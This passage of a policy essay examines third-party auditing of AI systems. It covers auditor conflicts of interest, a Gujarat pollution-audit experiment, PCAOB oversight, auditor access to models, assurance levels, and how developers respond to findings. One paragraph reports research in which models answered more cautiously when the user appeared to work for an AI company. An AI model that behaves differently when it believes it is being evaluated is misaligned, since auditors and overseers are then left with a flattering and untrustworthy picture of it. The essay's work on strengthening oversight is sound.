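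An auditor may also want a job or future access from the company being audited. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, imagines an evaluator who gets a lucrative job offer from a company halfway through evaluating it. The evaluator worries that a critical report would lose him the job and any future invitation to evaluate the company. Bak-Coleman uses the example to criticize AEF-1, the independence guidelines of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators. Bak-Coleman argues that the guidelines' employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers, and that the guidelines can't stop a company from using future access to pressure evaluators. The employment check looks fairly easy to fix, but the access problem will exist under any guidelines as long as companies decide who can evaluate them. Because the example is invented,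 it shows a weakness in the guidelines, not that any evaluator has softened a report.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and do no other significant business with the developer. It also rules out payment that depends on the findings, but seemingly not a flat fee.

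Some evaluators depend less than others on access from developers. In the discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a commenter from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, writes that being shut out by developers would set Redwood back but not threaten its existence. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that developers had done 68% of them in-house. The same few outside organisations appeared repeatedly, and some had funding from developers they helped to evaluate. This is a reason to worry about their independence, but it doesn't show whether their findings were more favourable to developers.

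### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants likely to pollute heavily had to submit a yearly audit. From 1996 each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure the pollution. As safeguards, the rules required audit teams to be recertified every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed false reports.

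Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000. At those prices, many auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly chose about half of 473 plants and changed four things for two years:

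1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

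The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of these plants, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

Under the old arrangement, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, an air pollutant, while the colleges reported 59%. The auditors' particulate readings also clustered suspiciously just under the limit, with about 73% falling between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings.

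The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, to roughly 5%. Auditors still placed 39% of particulate readings just under the limit, where the colleges found 14%, so some false reporting continued.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both arrangements at once. They reported more violations at the plants with the new terms than at the others, so better auditors don't explain the change.

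Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The fall was mostly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14, although the researchers give good reasons to think those readings were real. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

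The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing. They argue that the parts depend on each other. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even with some spot checks. If nobody checks the audits, a plant can add a bribe to the auditor's generous flat fee. If the fee is too low, even a randomly assigned auditor can't afford to take the measurements.

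### What carries over to AI

The conflict of interest is the same, and the Gujarat results suggest that rules that look strict may not be enough. The state already had certification, a limit on repeat audits and the threat of striking auditors off, but its audits were still close to useless. California's AB 1405 has different independence rules, but it also lets the audited company choose and pay its auditor.

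The remedy would be easiest to apply to bias audits of hiring tools, because New York City has many employers and every auditor has to calculate the same kind of impact ratio. The city could charge employers a fee, assign auditors from a pool and have a second firm recalculate a random 20% of the ratios from the original hiring records. This check would probably expose an audit based on random numbers.

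Gujarat's random assignment of auditors would be much harder to copy for safety audits of the largest AI developers. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants. If there were, say, five developers and three qualified auditors, a lottery would keep matching the same organisations, and it might assign a cybersecurity team to a question about biological weapons.

Paying auditors for accuracy also requires something close to a right answer. Two laboratories measuring emissions from the same chimney should get similar numbers, but two careful auditors can disagree about whether a chatbot's advice was unsafe. Paying one auditor to match the other would reward guessing what the other will think. It might be better to give auditors a test system with known faults hidden in it and pay them based on the share they find.

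Spot checks can't fix an audit whose scope is too narrow. The auditors in Gujarat were apparently making up readings, which a second visit can expose. But if an AI audit misleads because its scope leaves out children, a second auditor who repeats the same tests will get the same misleading result. To prevent this, whoever appoints the auditor would also have to set the scope.

### The comparison with financial auditing

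American companies also pay the firms that audit their accounts. After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 kept that arrangement but put the auditors under a new nonprofit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Duflo and colleagues note that the PCAOB decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Three former heads of the US securities regulator also argued for requiring companies to change audit firms periodically, but that proposal failed. Gujarat's three-year limit suggests that rotation alone might not have achieved much.

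PCAOB inspectors select some of a firm's finished audits and read the working papers to see whether the evidence supported the auditor's opinion. They inspect the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. The board found that the evidence fell short in about 40% of the audits it inspected in 2022, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. It picks many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. A poorly supported opinion can also be correct. But these rates are high for a profession with detailed standards and long experience.

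Several proposals would build something similar for AI. In *AI Auditing*, Farley and Lansang (2025) argue for compulsory audits by professional auditors who follow set standards under government oversight. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The government would have the final say over its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

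The analogy works well for record-keeping, because an inspector could check today whether an AI auditor tested the version named in the report, kept the transcripts and disclosed every comparison it ran. It works less well for the substance of an audit. A PCAOB inspector can compare an audit with accounting and auditing standards, but the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes checks on AI as fragmented and largely ad hoc. An inspector of AI audits would face the same lack of standards as California's agency.

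Legal liability could make this problem worse at first. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* relays a suggestion that, if auditors can be liable for false assurance as they are in finance, AI audits should stick as closely as possible to yes-or-no questions. An auditor facing that risk would readily certify that a filter was switched on. Certifying that the filter prevents enough harm would be more useful, but much riskier for the auditor.

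### How much should auditors see?

Even an auditor with no conflict of interest can report only on what the company reveals. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor who has a model's weights can search systematically for inputs that defeat a safeguard, instead of guessing as an ordinary user must. The auditor can also retrain a copy to see whether a little further training removes the model's guardrails, which Diakopoulos gives as a case where access to weights clearly helps. Training data, documentation and internal test results help the auditor decide where to look.

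Developers have three main objections to giving auditors wider access. It gives thieves more ways to steal the model, logs contain users' private conversations, and training methods are trade secrets. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, adds that outside assessments complement internal safety work but can't replace it, because internal teams know their systems so well. That is true, and it is also a reason to let outside auditors talk to those teams.

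The security objection is the strongest, and most replies to it involve supervised access, which doesn't require the auditor to take away a copy of the weights. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few members of the audit team on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise material that nobody outside the company may read. The summary has an obvious weakness if the company also controls the system that writes it.

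*Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, sets out a matrix of kinds of access and their risks, developed in workshops with experts, including developers' staff. This seems better than treating access as all or nothing, since reading a policy document and downloading a model carry very different risks. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) treats privacy as a concern for both sides. The developer wants to protect its model, and the auditor needs to protect its test questions because a developer that sees them can train on them.

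Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more ambitious offer in September 2026, when he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic, they would get access comparable to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings. The company could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable.

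Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents can be as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. He also warned that evaluators who have a desk at the company and go to staff drinks will find it hard to criticise their new friends. Both points are persuasive, but they conflict, because the access auditors need may also make them less critical. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter offers a partial solution, which is to embed several organisations at once and let them publish their disagreements with each other and with the company's staff.

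Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". The dispute over METR's redacted November report suggests she may be right. A third party, such as a regulator, could limit the problem by reading the full text and ruling on each redaction.

Inside access can also distort what an auditor sees. Krywko describes research in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but varied who they appeared to be talking to. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but an embedded auditor who tests only through a staff account could get a slightly flattering picture. The audit should include some tests from ordinary accounts.

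Researchers who audit a system without the developer's invitation need legal protection. Automated testing can break a website's terms of service, and some auditors fear prosecution under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Farley and Lansang quote one who called the biggest barrier "probably legal", and they note that such fears persisted after a federal court declined in 2020 to treat breaking those terms for research as a crime under the Act. Brundage and colleagues propose *safe harbours*, which would protect good-faith researchers as long as they follow established good practice. These would place little burden on developers because they don't require them to reveal anything, but they also wouldn't give researchers access to the logs.

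### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit report need to know how much the auditor had to take on trust. AVERI (the research institute of the lead author, Miles Brundage) and its partners propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess particular systems, relying heavily on information from the company | The best of existing practice; proposed as the starting point for all frontier developers |
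| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still less on trust and examine more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The table shows that no audit could yet rule out significant deception by a determined company. A label like this on every report would be useful, particularly for readers who think "audited" means more than it does.

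The levels describe how confident an auditor can be, so a high level wouldn't make up for a poor choice of what to audit. The scheme covers misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social effects such as addiction to AI. Discrimination isn't a category of its own, though an auditor could perhaps treat it as unintended behaviour. An AAL-2 audit might therefore give good assurance about model theft without examining whether a system discriminates when shortlisting job applicants.

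### Comparing the remedies

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group, published *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* in September 2026. The paper helps in comparing these ideas because it starts from how outside assessment can fail. Such assessment could miss the most important ways that risks arise, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than it protects the public. The Center cites New York City's law, whose scope was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

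Another proposed remedy is an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. Leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing one, according to Rubio-Licht (2026) in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision.

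| Remedy | What it does well | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment and pooled pay | The auditor no longer needs the company's goodwill | Somebody still has to set the scope; few auditors are qualified |
| Spot checks | Expose invented or careless results | A repeat of the wrong test gives the wrong reassurance |
| An auditor of auditors | Can remove bad auditors | Needs agreed standards to judge the substance |
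| Supervised inside access | Reveals risks that users can't see | The company can redact, and closeness may soften criticism |
| Safe harbours | Outsiders decide which harms to test | No logs or internals |
| Industry standards body | Could give every developer the same tests | The companies under test may shape the tests |

Of the remedies in the table, safe harbours best address the danger of neglected harms, because a group that represents disabled job applicants, for example, could test what matters to its members without a developer's permission. Inside access does the most to uncover hidden risks. Neither does much about an auditor who wants to be hired again, so assignment and spot checks still matter. An industry body is the remedy most likely to protect the companies, unless people outside the industry control its tests and budget.

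The first priority for hiring audits should probably be to stop employers from choosing their own auditors, and to pay for spot checks from the same fund as the audits. For the largest developers, which have few auditors to choose from anyway, guaranteeing auditors the right to publish looks more urgent.

### Who has to act on a finding

Diakopoulos points out that an audit only produces information, which other people have to use. Their record so far is poor. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, collected 449 evaluation reports on frontier models by governments, academics and evaluation organisations. The reports contained 1,120 findings, of which 211 were adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard. The study rated 179 findings as significant risks. For 154 of these (86%),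 it found no specific and proportionate response publicly documented by the company.

A response counted only if the company described a particular fix, such as a new safeguard, and explicitly credited the finding. Companies may therefore have fixed some of the 86% of problems recorded as having no response. A developer that quietly retrained its model after reading a report, for example, would count as not responding. But outsiders can't tell whether a company that said nothing fixed the problem or ignored it, and the next auditor doesn't know what to retest.

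Governments did little more. The researchers documented some policy use for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and binding action in only one case.

The Gujarat regulator was much more forceful than New York City's. In the year before the experiment, about one plant in ten had its water or electricity cut off at least once, and the harshest penalties went to plants far over the limit. The researchers think this is why the dirtiest plants reduced their pollution most once the readings became more reliable. If the state had never punished anyone, honest auditors would probably have produced accurate reports without reducing pollution. New York City's audits were much closer to that situation because enforcement was weak.

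Audit findings are easier to act on when the audit uses a defined standard. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) notes that such assessments can trigger mandatory repairs or determine whether a product may be sold. The Belfer Center study recommends formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and verifying the fixes, like those in other industries.

If an auditor found that the medical assistant gave wrong doses for children, the company would have to say publicly, by a set date, what it will change or why it won't. The auditor would then retest the assistant with new questions. If it still failed, a regulator would need the power to make the company stop it from answering questions about children's doses.
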